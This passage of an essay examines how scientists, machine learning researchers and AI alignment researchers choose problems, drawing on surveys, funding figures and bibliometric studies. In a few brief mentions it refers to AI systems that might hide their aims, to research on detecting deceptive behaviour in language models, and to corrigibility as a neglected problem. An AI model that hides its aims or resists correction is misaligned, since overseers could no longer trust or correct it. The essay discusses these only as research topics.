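A funder could test these explanations by recording scientists' interests and then randomly changing their circumstances. Suppose 1,500 scientists each list ten problems they could work on, including their current one. They privately rank the problems by interest, as if all were equally easy to fund, carry out and publish. The funder draws one problem at random from the middle of each ranking and randomly divides the scientists into three equal groups. Everyone gets the same amount of money. The first group can spend it on anything, the second only on the problem drawn from their ranking, and the third only on their current project.

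Researchers would follow everyone for six years, including two years after the funding ended, and ask for a new ranking each year. They would need laboratory records as well as papers to include abandoned projects.

If funding limits had kept scientists from the problems they ranked highest, those given unrestricted money should move to those problems. For example, 40% might start work on their favourite new problem within two years, compared with 10% of those who had to stay with their current project. If almost nobody moved, money was not what stopped them, although a lack of skills or tools still could be.

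If rewards shape taste, scientists paid to work on the drawn problem should come to rank it higher and should still do so after the funding ends. But they might also rank it higher because they learned it was better than they had thought. To separate these explanations, the funder could attach a prestigious prize to half of the drawn problems and announce that it chose that half by lottery. The choice would not depend on a problem's quality, so any extra interest in the prize problems would suggest that the reward itself had an effect.

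The same experiment could show how often people leave out a reason. Suppose 35% of scientists offered money to work on the drawn problem take it up, compared with 5% of those who have to spend the money on their current project. If the offer put nobody off the problem, about 30 of every 35 scientists who took it up in the first group, or 86%, did so because of the money. If only 40% of them mention money when asked for their reasons, at least 46% have left out a reason that changed their choice. Researchers could calculate this without knowing which scientists left it out.

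Half the scientists could give their reasons anonymously and half in a statement for the funder's website. If the anonymous group mentioned money much more often, the others probably knew about its influence and preferred not to say so. But money tied to a named problem is hard to overlook, so this test would miss influences that scientists don't notice. To study those influences, researchers could adapt Chupilkin's experiment on AI agents by showing scientists a list of open problems with randomly assigned popularity figures and then asking why they picked the ones they did.

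Ranking ten problems might itself remind a scientist of one she had neglected. So the funder would also need to give unrestricted money to a group that had not ranked any problems, and compare how often the two groups changed direction.

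## How machine learning researchers choose problems

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its most successful idea is the neural network, a system of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on the brain, that gets better at a task as it processes more data. Neural networks were unpopular for decades. Some researchers took them up when most of their colleagues considered them a dead end, and many more joined once the subject was fashionable.

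### Early and late arrivals

By the 1960s researchers had built an early neural network called the perceptron, but some highly respected figures in AI declared the concept fundamentally flawed. By the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people worldwide were still working on neural networks. Interest revived in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade the field had several thousand researchers. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reports that some courses had to turn students away and that a study for the US military's research agency recommended spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years.

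In February 1990, just after this boom, Rappa and Debackere sent a survey to about 2,000 neural network researchers in 35 countries, and 720 replied (*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, 1991). They called the quarter who had entered the field earliest "pioneers". Their analysis covers 377 academics, including 95 pioneers. These academics rated how much various factors had influenced their decision to enter the field.

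*An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field* (Rappa and Debackere, 1995) found that intellectual interest had influenced pioneers more than later entrants. Funding, the hope of recognition, the opinions of leading researchers and other people's successes had influenced the pioneers less. The pioneers were also more committed and planned to continue for more than ten years, compared with two to five years for later entrants. The groups differed on ten of twelve possible reasons for leaving, all except a loss of intellectual challenge and rising costs. Early and late entrants still differed after accounting for cohort and experience.

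The survey is weaker evidence than it seems that people who open up a field follow their own taste. The pioneers could hardly have joined for funding or the approval of leading researchers, since there was little of either. Later arrivals might have given the same answers if they had started in 1970. The survey also reached only people who were still publishing on neural networks in 1988 and 1989. It missed anyone who joined in 1970 out of fascination and gave up five years later, so the pioneers were bound to look persistent.

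Nearly 70% of the pioneers had been students when they started, compared with about 54% of the later arrivals. Rappa and Debackere suggest that students are free to take up an unpopular subject because they have no reputation to lose. Another possible explanation they give is that pioneers who started after their degrees were about ten years older and more likely to have retired by 1990. Some of the pioneering students may also have been following a supervisor's taste, since pioneers and later arrivals reported similar encouragement from their supervisors.

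### Staying put during the deep learning revolution

After the neural network boom of the 1980s, many machine learning researchers still regarded large neural networks as impractical and inelegant, and preferred other statistical methods. Then, in December 2012, a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs with far fewer errors than earlier systems. Within a few years, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became the dominant approach in the field.

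*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026, first released in 2025) examined what happened to researchers who kept to their earlier directions. It followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and covered their papers there until 2022. It scored each researcher's persistence each year from 0 to 100, by how closely the text of that year's papers resembled their earlier ones.

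After 2012, ten more points of persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but the papers ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among those at the same conference that year. This citation gap was almost zero for papers from 2013 to 2015 and grew gradually to about 2.8 percentile points by 2022, so researchers seem to have had a few years to change direction before persistence hurt their citation ranking much.

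Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year and found that topic popularity accounted for only about a fifth of the effect, so it can't be explained mainly by persistent researchers staying on topics that others were leaving. Still, the effect is small and not firmly established as causal. When they matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent researcher published on average 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was too small to distinguish from chance. The main estimates also rest on only about 2,700 of the original researchers, because measuring persistence requires papers from more than one year.

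By contrast, Hill and colleagues found a "pivot penalty": papers that depart from their author's earlier work usually do worse. Bao and colleagues think a sudden shift in a field is an exception because it makes established expertise less valuable. Moving into deep learning may also have been easier than most changes of field. A statistician who took it up could still use much of her mathematics and go to the same conferences, whereas an immunologist who takes up memory research has to learn a new subject and get to know new colleagues.

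The persistence score counts changes of method as well as changes of problem, so a researcher who had always studied speech recognition but switched to neural networks would seem to have changed problems. It also compares researchers only with their own past. Someone who had worked continuously on neural networks since 1985 would score as high as someone who had stuck with the methods that neural networks replaced, and in 2005 few of their colleagues could have told which of the two was right.

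Persistence may have made sense for someone who wanted a job or a promotion. A rough measure of total impact, the number of papers multiplied by their citation rank, rose with persistence. The researchers who had recently published most were the least likely to change direction, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

### Benchmarks

AlexNet won people over partly because it did so well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a benchmark. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare methods. Researchers had long trained a system on some of their data and tested it on the rest. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), they began to reuse the same datasets as benchmarks after a graduate student, David Aha, put several online in the late 1980s.

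A benchmark makes a problem much more doable because a researcher doesn't have to collect data or persuade reviewers that her measure of success is fair, and she may learn within days whether an idea works. A good score also helps her career. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) argues that competing on a famous dataset earns researchers social credibility, even when a less famous one would suit their question better. It also found that research became concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020.

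Other counts from around that time show heavy use of a few datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10% of datasets for language processing were used in as many papers as the other 90%. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every area it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used one of that area's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same dataset, KITTI, which contains data from sensors on a car.

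Researchers' preferred datasets have changed since then. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracked papers from 22 conferences and found that the use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, while the use of datasets that test reasoning grew very rapidly. This is consistent with researchers wanting benchmarks on which they can still show progress, since a new method has little room to improve on systems that already get nearly everything right.

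Researchers can use the same dataset to study different problems. One might use ImageNet to make neural networks smaller, while another uses it to find out why they make mistakes. Counting dataset use therefore probably makes researchers' problems look more similar than they are, much as counting citations to a famous protein method does for biologists' problems.

Benchmarks may also widen the choice of methods while narrowing the choice of problems. Suppose a researcher in 2012 had claimed that neural networks were a better approach to vision. Reviewers who disliked neural networks could have dismissed her arguments more easily than a much lower error rate on a test they already accepted. She would have had no such evidence to offer if she had studied a question with no agreed score, such as whether people can tell when to distrust a system.

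### Hardware that suits some ideas

The main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but for decades nobody had the computers or the data to use them on a large scale. The chips that changed this, graphics processors, came from the video game industry. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

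A method that runs efficiently on existing chips has an advantage, and a researcher who chooses it may simply be choosing a doable problem. But it is harmful to treat a failure caused by hardware as evidence against the idea itself. Someone who watched neural networks struggle in the 1990s could easily have blamed the idea rather than the slow computers, and taught her students to avoid neural networks.

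Success can then reinforce itself. Once deep learning worked, it attracted money for more data and more suitable chips, which made it work better still. Hooker worries that specialised chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path of research ideas". *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) likewise argues that chips designed for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, could keep researchers from alternatives such as text diffusion, even if these would be better in the long run.

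*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to make the chips.

The evidence for the hardware lottery is mostly historical. Historians can point to ideas that failed at first and succeeded later, but nobody has a list of good ideas that never succeeded. Researchers can also use the theory to excuse almost any failure. Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher at MIT, has said that he draws inspiration from backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, which for decades "didn't really accomplish anything". He hoped that his own work might succeed in the same way, perhaps in another couple of decades. It may, but a researcher whose idea will never work could express the same hope.

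### Companies and computing power

Training a large neural network takes a great deal of computing power, and companies have most of it. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Without enough computing power, an academic may need a company's help to study how the largest models behave during training, but not to study a small model.

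Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure whether companies were also making research less varied. They used a collection of 1.84 million preprints, posted up to August 2020, and software that sorted the AI papers among them into topics by the words in their abstracts. One of their measures of diversity was, in simplified form,

diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic 1 × share of topic 2 × distance between them),

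where topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, 0.8 apart. If each has half of the papers, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one has 90% of them, it falls to about 0.07. The number of papers makes no difference, so a field can become ten times larger without becoming any more diverse.

About 60% of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018, but AI research had stopped becoming more diverse. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and were more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on ethical and social questions, and on uses in areas such as health.

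This fits Aghion and colleagues' prediction that companies narrow research, but it doesn't show that companies changed anyone's mind. They may have hired people who already preferred deep learning, or deep learning may have been the most promising approach for everyone. Academics might also have followed the companies without pressure, because the exciting results were there. The data end before chatbots based on large language models became popular, so they can't show whether the field has narrowed or broadened since.

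Companies sometimes influence research more directly. Klinger and colleagues describe how Google opposed the publication of a paper on the ethical risks of large language models. The dispute eventually led to the dismissal of two of the company's leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that the industry's focus on these models drew researchers away from work that needs fewer resources. A single case can't show how often companies interfere, but other employees who heard about it might have avoided similar questions without being told to.

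### How researchers justify their work

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2022) examined the justifications given for research projects in 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The most common values in the papers included performance, efficiency, novelty and building on past work.

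These results are better evidence of which reasons the field accepts than of researchers' motives, because researchers write a paper's introduction after the work is done, and for reviewers. A researcher may have chosen to study how cars detect pedestrians because a friend died in an accident, but her paper will probably begin with her method's accuracy on the KITTI benchmark, because that is what reviewers ask about. The accepted reasons can still affect which problems people choose, since a student who reads hundreds of such papers will learn that she needs to improve some measured result.

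Interviews get somewhat closer to researchers' own reasons. Gururaja and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in language processing about what had shaped their field. The interviewees described recurring cycles as well as unprecedented changes, including changes in benchmark culture and shared software. Shared software can influence problem choice much as hardware does, because a student is likely to start with a model she can quickly download and run. But the interviewees were describing what shaped the whole field, so they were partly explaining other people's behaviour.

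### Conferences and AI-written papers

In machine learning, a paper at a leading conference counts for about as much as a journal article does in other fields, so what reviewers accept strongly influences what researchers try. The number of submissions has become very large. ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013, published 5,163 papers in its first ten years. For 2026 alone, it received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, just under four per submission.

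Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, present a model of how this pressure could discourage exploration. Authors choose between safe work, designed to get accepted, and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and judging them quickly by superficial signs of quality. If x is the share of authors who do safe work and y is the share of reviews that are quick, then

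extra reward for safe work = α + βy

extra reward for quick reviewing = γ + κx.

Both β and κ are positive. Quick reviews make safe work more attractive, and if safe work leads to more submissions, reviewers have a reason to hurry.

Suppose α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 6. Safe work is then the better choice for authors when more than 40% of reviews are quick, and quick reviewing is the better choice for reviewers when more than half of authors do safe work. If 30% of reviews are quick and 40% of authors do safe work, both shares will shrink until nearly all authors explore and nearly all reviewers check carefully. If the shares start at 60% and 70%, both will grow until nearly all authors do safe work and nearly all reviews are quick. The same rules and people can produce either result, and no author or reviewer can gain by being the first to change.

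AI can upset this balance by making safe papers easier to produce. If that raises α from −2 to −1, safe work becomes the better choice for authors once 20% of reviews are quick. In the first example, safe work would then start to spread, and whether quick reviewing also spread would depend on how fast authors and reviewers adjusted.

This is only a model, and Liu and colleagues present it as a warning, not a forecast. They cite some evidence for parts of it. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but the language model GPT-4o wasn't. In another study, AI reviewers gave more weight to technical soundness and less to novelty than human experts did. An evaluation of The AI Scientist found that coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments, and that it labeled established techniques as new. GPT-4o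 and The AI Scientist both date from 2024, and current systems are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence about how AI affects research now.

Better AI could also encourage exploration, because α depends on how much longer exploratory work takes than safe work. Suppose an exploratory project takes ten months and a safe one takes four. If AI halves the time for both, the gap shrinks from six months to three, and researchers give up less by exploring. If AI instead cuts only the safe project, to one month, the gap grows to nine months, and safe work becomes more tempting.

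## Whether AI alignment research is likely to differ

Alignment researchers mostly use the same methods, models and conferences as other machine learning researchers, so many of the same pressures should affect them. But many joined the field because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a few funders and companies pay for much of the work. Either difference could change how they choose problems. No known study has followed individual alignment researchers over time to see what they work on and when they switch problems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the share of safety research in 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by venue and year, not by person.

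### The field in 2026

Most figures cover AI safety, which includes alignment as well as misuse, security and policy. According to a September 2025 count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 worked on policy and other non-technical areas. Large employers in the technical count included the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40) and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems (31).

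These numbers are very rough. The 2025 count listed 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, while Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, put the company's safety staff at around 200. Olson estimated that four leading AI companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their employees. The 2025 count also left out academics who study alignment without calling it AI safety.

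About 20% of the technical people in that count worked at organisations that focus on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network. Another 16% worked at organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. About 1% worked at organisations devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. These shares are imprecise because each organisation has a single label, so everyone at Anthropic counts as an interpretability researcher. A third of the total worked at places with a mixture of topics.

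Funding is growing much faster than the number of people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which includes grants for policy, gives these estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
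| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The totals include some money twice because funders also give to each other.

### What alignment researchers say

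In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

They also expected their colleagues to see alignment research and work on AI capabilities as mutually exclusive, but most didn't, and they overestimated how much their community valued intelligence compared with collaboration and hard work. A researcher who chooses a problem because she thinks her colleagues will approve may therefore be mistaken. But opinions about the field don't show why each respondent chose her own problem, and many people have joined the field since the survey.

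*Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of safety and security research for importance and tractability, to find areas that score well on both. Such a ranking can help a funder decide what to fund this year. It also favors tractable work, so a vital problem that nobody knows how to start on can rank below a moderately important one. Newer surveys ask about narrower matters. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), for example, asked about the obstacles to research with human participants.

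First-person accounts give more detail about individual choices. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, treats research taste as a skill that people can learn through practice, feedback and mentorship. He describes his own taste as partly a feeling of excitement about unexpected structure and aversion to messiness. By contrast, *Two rules for good research taste*, by agarriga, warns against methods whose main attraction is their equations. A sense of elegance can evidently help or mislead researchers, and they may not know which until much later.

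Nanda suggests that beginners start with the skills that give the fastest feedback. They learn within hours whether an experiment works, within weeks whether they should have dropped a project, and within months or longer whether their research ideas are good. In alignment, however, a project that goes well within months may turn out to be irrelevant to AI systems five years later. Researchers who learn from the feedback available now could become very good at spotting problems that yield results but get little practice at spotting problems that will matter.

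### How each driver compares

The table gives a judgement on each driver and separates what people have observed in alignment from what is only inferred from other sciences.

| Driver | Likely strength compared with other sciences | Observed in alignment | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career motives | Weaker | Many enter for the mission | The mission outweighs career rewards |
| Doability | Equal or stronger | Much work uses current models | Researchers choose it because it is easier |
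| Switching costs | Weaker for newcomers | Grants pay people to enter | Skills carry over between topics |
| Funders' influence | Stronger | One funder gives most of the money | Researchers adapt their choices to it |
| Crowding | Unclear | Funders report many unfilled gaps | Popular topics still attract too many people |
| Company direction | Stronger | Companies reorganise safety teams | Staff change problems as a result |

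### A mission with a deadline

Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should care less than most scientists about citations and salary, but they may care just as much about what their colleagues think. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, particularly the part rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The ethnographers found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

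Pay still matters too. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that the organisation often encourages grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for talented people. This suggests that the mission alone does not attract enough of them.

The same post says that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Someone who believes this has little reason to build a record for a tenure decision in seven years, and less reason to start a slow project. Suppose she can spend five years on one project with an expected value of 150, or on five one-year projects worth 20 each on average. With plenty of time, she should choose the long project, because the short ones total only 100. Now suppose that each year brings a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives and makes unfinished work useless. She then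 has only a 33% chance of finishing the long project, so its expected value falls to 49, while the total for the five short projects falls to 54.

Short timelines can weaken one career incentive, the pursuit of a long-term reputation, and still lead researchers to the quick projects that a career-minded scientist would choose. An observer who saw only a researcher's papers couldn't tell whether she chose quick projects because of short timelines or to advance her career.

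### Working where the light is

The researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay, that most AI safety researchers work on "problems which are easy, rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He describes a researcher who thinks about a central problem, sees nowhere to start, and switches to something easier without quite noticing. He says people who do this produce results, which attract others. He partly blames recruitment through student clubs, which he thinks brings in people who aren't skilled enough to make a start on the hardest problems.

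One reply compares alignment with research on language. Some specialists used to insist that neural networks were missing the essence of language, but the networks kept improving. Work that looks superficial can therefore turn out to be the main way a field advances. This is a good reason not to dismiss a whole field, but it doesn't show that alignment will go the same way, because a language model that fails is usually easy to spot and an AI system that hides its aims may not be.

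An organiser of ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth had praised, found the dismissal too sweeping. He defended research on how people can use AI to supervise other AI, and pointed out that demonstrations of alarming behaviour may influence policy even if they contribute little to science. This seems right, and it shows that Wentworth's case against easy work assumes that the hard problems are the main obstacle to safety. Another critic doubted that people avoid hard problems at all, because the community rewards anyone who explains a new difficulty. Wentworth insisted that they do, but neither offered evidence beyond personal experience.

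Some evidence fits his description of where people work. Longterm Wiki (2026) records that in 2024, 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, which researchers can build and run on existing models. Interpretability researchers have also become more practical. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field's research agendas, describes a "pragmatic" branch whose researchers use simple tools on concrete safety problems and have given up on fully reverse-engineering a network.

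*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches research agendas to problems that one school of thought considers central. It lists 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values but only six that could help with corrigibility, which means keeping an AI system willing to accept correction or shutdown. This is weak evidence that corrigibility is neglected, because an agenda may involve one person or fifty.

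Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap. According to Manifund, a small fund for corrigibility research attracted more than 100 applicants to its first round in 2026 and gave eight of them a total of $132,000. Plenty of people were apparently willing to try, though some of those turned down may have had poor ideas. Larger sums have since gone to difficult theoretical work. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will expand "rigorous alignment research", and $10 million towards an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Wentworth's complaint may therefore be less accurate in 2026 than it was in 2024.

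### Moving in and moving around

Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to learn a new subject, but AI safety now has several. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. Organisers of short research fellowships expect to train another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. For someone with a background in machine learning, entering AI safety must be far easier than moving from immunology to neuroscience.

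However, these programmes pay people to enter the field, and a researcher who already works on interpretability may get no similar help to take up agent foundations. If other sciences are a guide, she will keep to the methods she knows. The field is young, but that only means most of its researchers haven't had time to form fixed habits.

The fellowships may also spread a few people's interests widely. Experienced researchers who can supervise fellows are scarce, and fellows usually work on something their mentor already understands. If fellows stay as close to their mentors' topics as the scientists in Xing and colleagues' study did, the topics that mentors happened to favour in 2026 could dominate the field for years. Nobody has checked what fellows study after they leave.

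### When one funder gives most of the money

Biologists can apply to 24 institutes and centres within the NIH alone, while AI safety has fewer independent sources of money than it has funders. Dustin Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is helping to pay for the first grants from a newer funder, Lightcone Commons. The research organisation FAR.AI had more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters.

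AI safety also has just a few dozen grantmakers worldwide, and a typical grant from Coefficient Giving needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes decisions fast and gives a handful of people's research taste a great deal of influence.

Funders also publish lists of the research they want. Open Philanthropy (2025) named 21 research areas in a call for proposals, from monitoring a model's internal activity to "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Open Philanthropy's list covers very different interests, so a dominant funder doesn't have to produce a narrow field. But a researcher whose idea fits none of the listed areas has fewer other funders to approach than a biologist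 would.

Even a dominant funder can't get the research it wants just by offering to pay for it. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a Coefficient Giving post, lukeprog (2025) says that most activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Coefficient Giving then started *Project Tailwind*, a search for founders to take on "critical, basic problems that no one owns". This is what one would expect from Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to redirect established scientists. Coefficient Giving may do better than the NIH did, because it can pay for whole new organisations, which hire people who have no earlier topic to return to.

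Some funders deliberately divide grant decisions among many people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people make fast grants from their own budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, and Lightcone Commons relies on 15 part-time evaluators. If these people have different tastes, an unusual project needs support from only one or two of them, but dividing the decisions helps such projects less if everyone reads the same forums.

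### Crowding without prizes

Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, so the field as a whole doesn't seem crowded, though particular topics still could be. Hill and Stein measured how often teams race to publish the same protein structure, but nobody appears to have measured how often alignment teams race to publish the same result.

Unselfish researchers who agree about which problem is most promising will all work on it, like Kitcher's truth-seeking chemists. Alignment research can therefore become crowded even if its researchers care about safety and would be glad if someone else solved the problem.

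They can avoid this by asking how much they would add instead of which problem is best. In the earlier example of ten scientists, someone who cared only about the total would leave the crowded problem, even though she would get less credit. Effective altruists routinely look for neglected problems in this way. To do it well, a researcher has to know what others are working on, which is easier in a small field, and how good the neglected problem is. Judging that depends on research taste, and people who trained together may share the same blind spots.

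*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. This is evidence of separation only to the extent that the two groups are similar in size. If researchers chose co-authors at random, the figure would be 50% with equally large groups and 82% with one group containing 90% of the researchers.

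### Safety teams inside AI companies

Companies that build AI also employ many of the people who study its safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any major American university in the study. The paper concludes that business incentives increasingly shape these companies' research priorities.

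Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the same three companies' papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted 80 papers into nine approaches and identified two more that academics and nonprofits were exploring but on which the companies had published nothing. They also considered how much incentive companies have to pursue each approach. For example, a method that makes a chatbot better at following instructions helps sell the chatbot, while a method that matters only for much more powerful systems may earn nothing for years.

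Published papers are an incomplete record of what companies study. A company may keep safety research secret so that attackers can't learn from it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure safety's share of each company's publications. Readers pointed out that the analysis had missed many of Anthropic's informal safety reports, which made that share look too small, and that companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, which made it look too large.

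Reorganisations are more direct evidence of company control. In *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, the Chinese journalist 苗 (2026) describes several at OpenAI. The company set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to study how to align AI smarter than people, and disbanded it in May 2024. In September 2024 it set up a "mission alignment" team, which it disbanded in February 2026, moving the six members to research and product teams. It later placed its safety teams under a vice-president for research and safety, with the stated aim of involving them earlier in decisions about models and products.

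This could improve problem choice, because safety staff will see real problems sooner, but it could also leave less time for problems that don't affect the next release. Determining which happened would require knowing what the six people worked on before and after.

Researchers can also leave and continue the same work elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and built a team there to pursue the same line of research. This fits the suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that staff values may matter as well as company incentives. But Leike was unusually senior, and few junior researchers could persuade a rival company to build a team around their interests.

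A mission-driven employer also may not stay mission-driven. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension at Anthropic between people who joined because they feared AI and people who hope to profit from its stock market listing. It also describes the company's split from the safety movement that helped create it.

### Independence or conformity

One argument that alignment researchers are freer than most scientists to follow their own judgement is that they care more about the result than the credit, many don't expect to need a long academic career, and funders will pay them to change direction. The argument against is that they learn from a few mentors, belong to the same small community, and depend on one very large funder or a few companies.

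The pessimistic view has more direct evidence, because the concentration of money and jobs in alignment is documented. The claim that the field's mission frees researchers to choose problems differently is mostly inferred from their reasons for joining. But concentration doesn't necessarily lead to conformity. If the dominant funder has good taste and likes unusual ideas, alignment researchers could explore more widely than biomedical researchers do.

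Both could also be right about different pressures. A researcher may not care at all about tenure and still worry about what a few dozen grantmakers think of her proposal. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is expected to commit $1 billion in 2026. To measure how much grantmakers influence researchers, someone could compare those whose organisations received large new grants with similar researchers whose organisations didn't. Their drafts and code, as well as their papers, could show who took up new problems and who did more work on the problems they already had.
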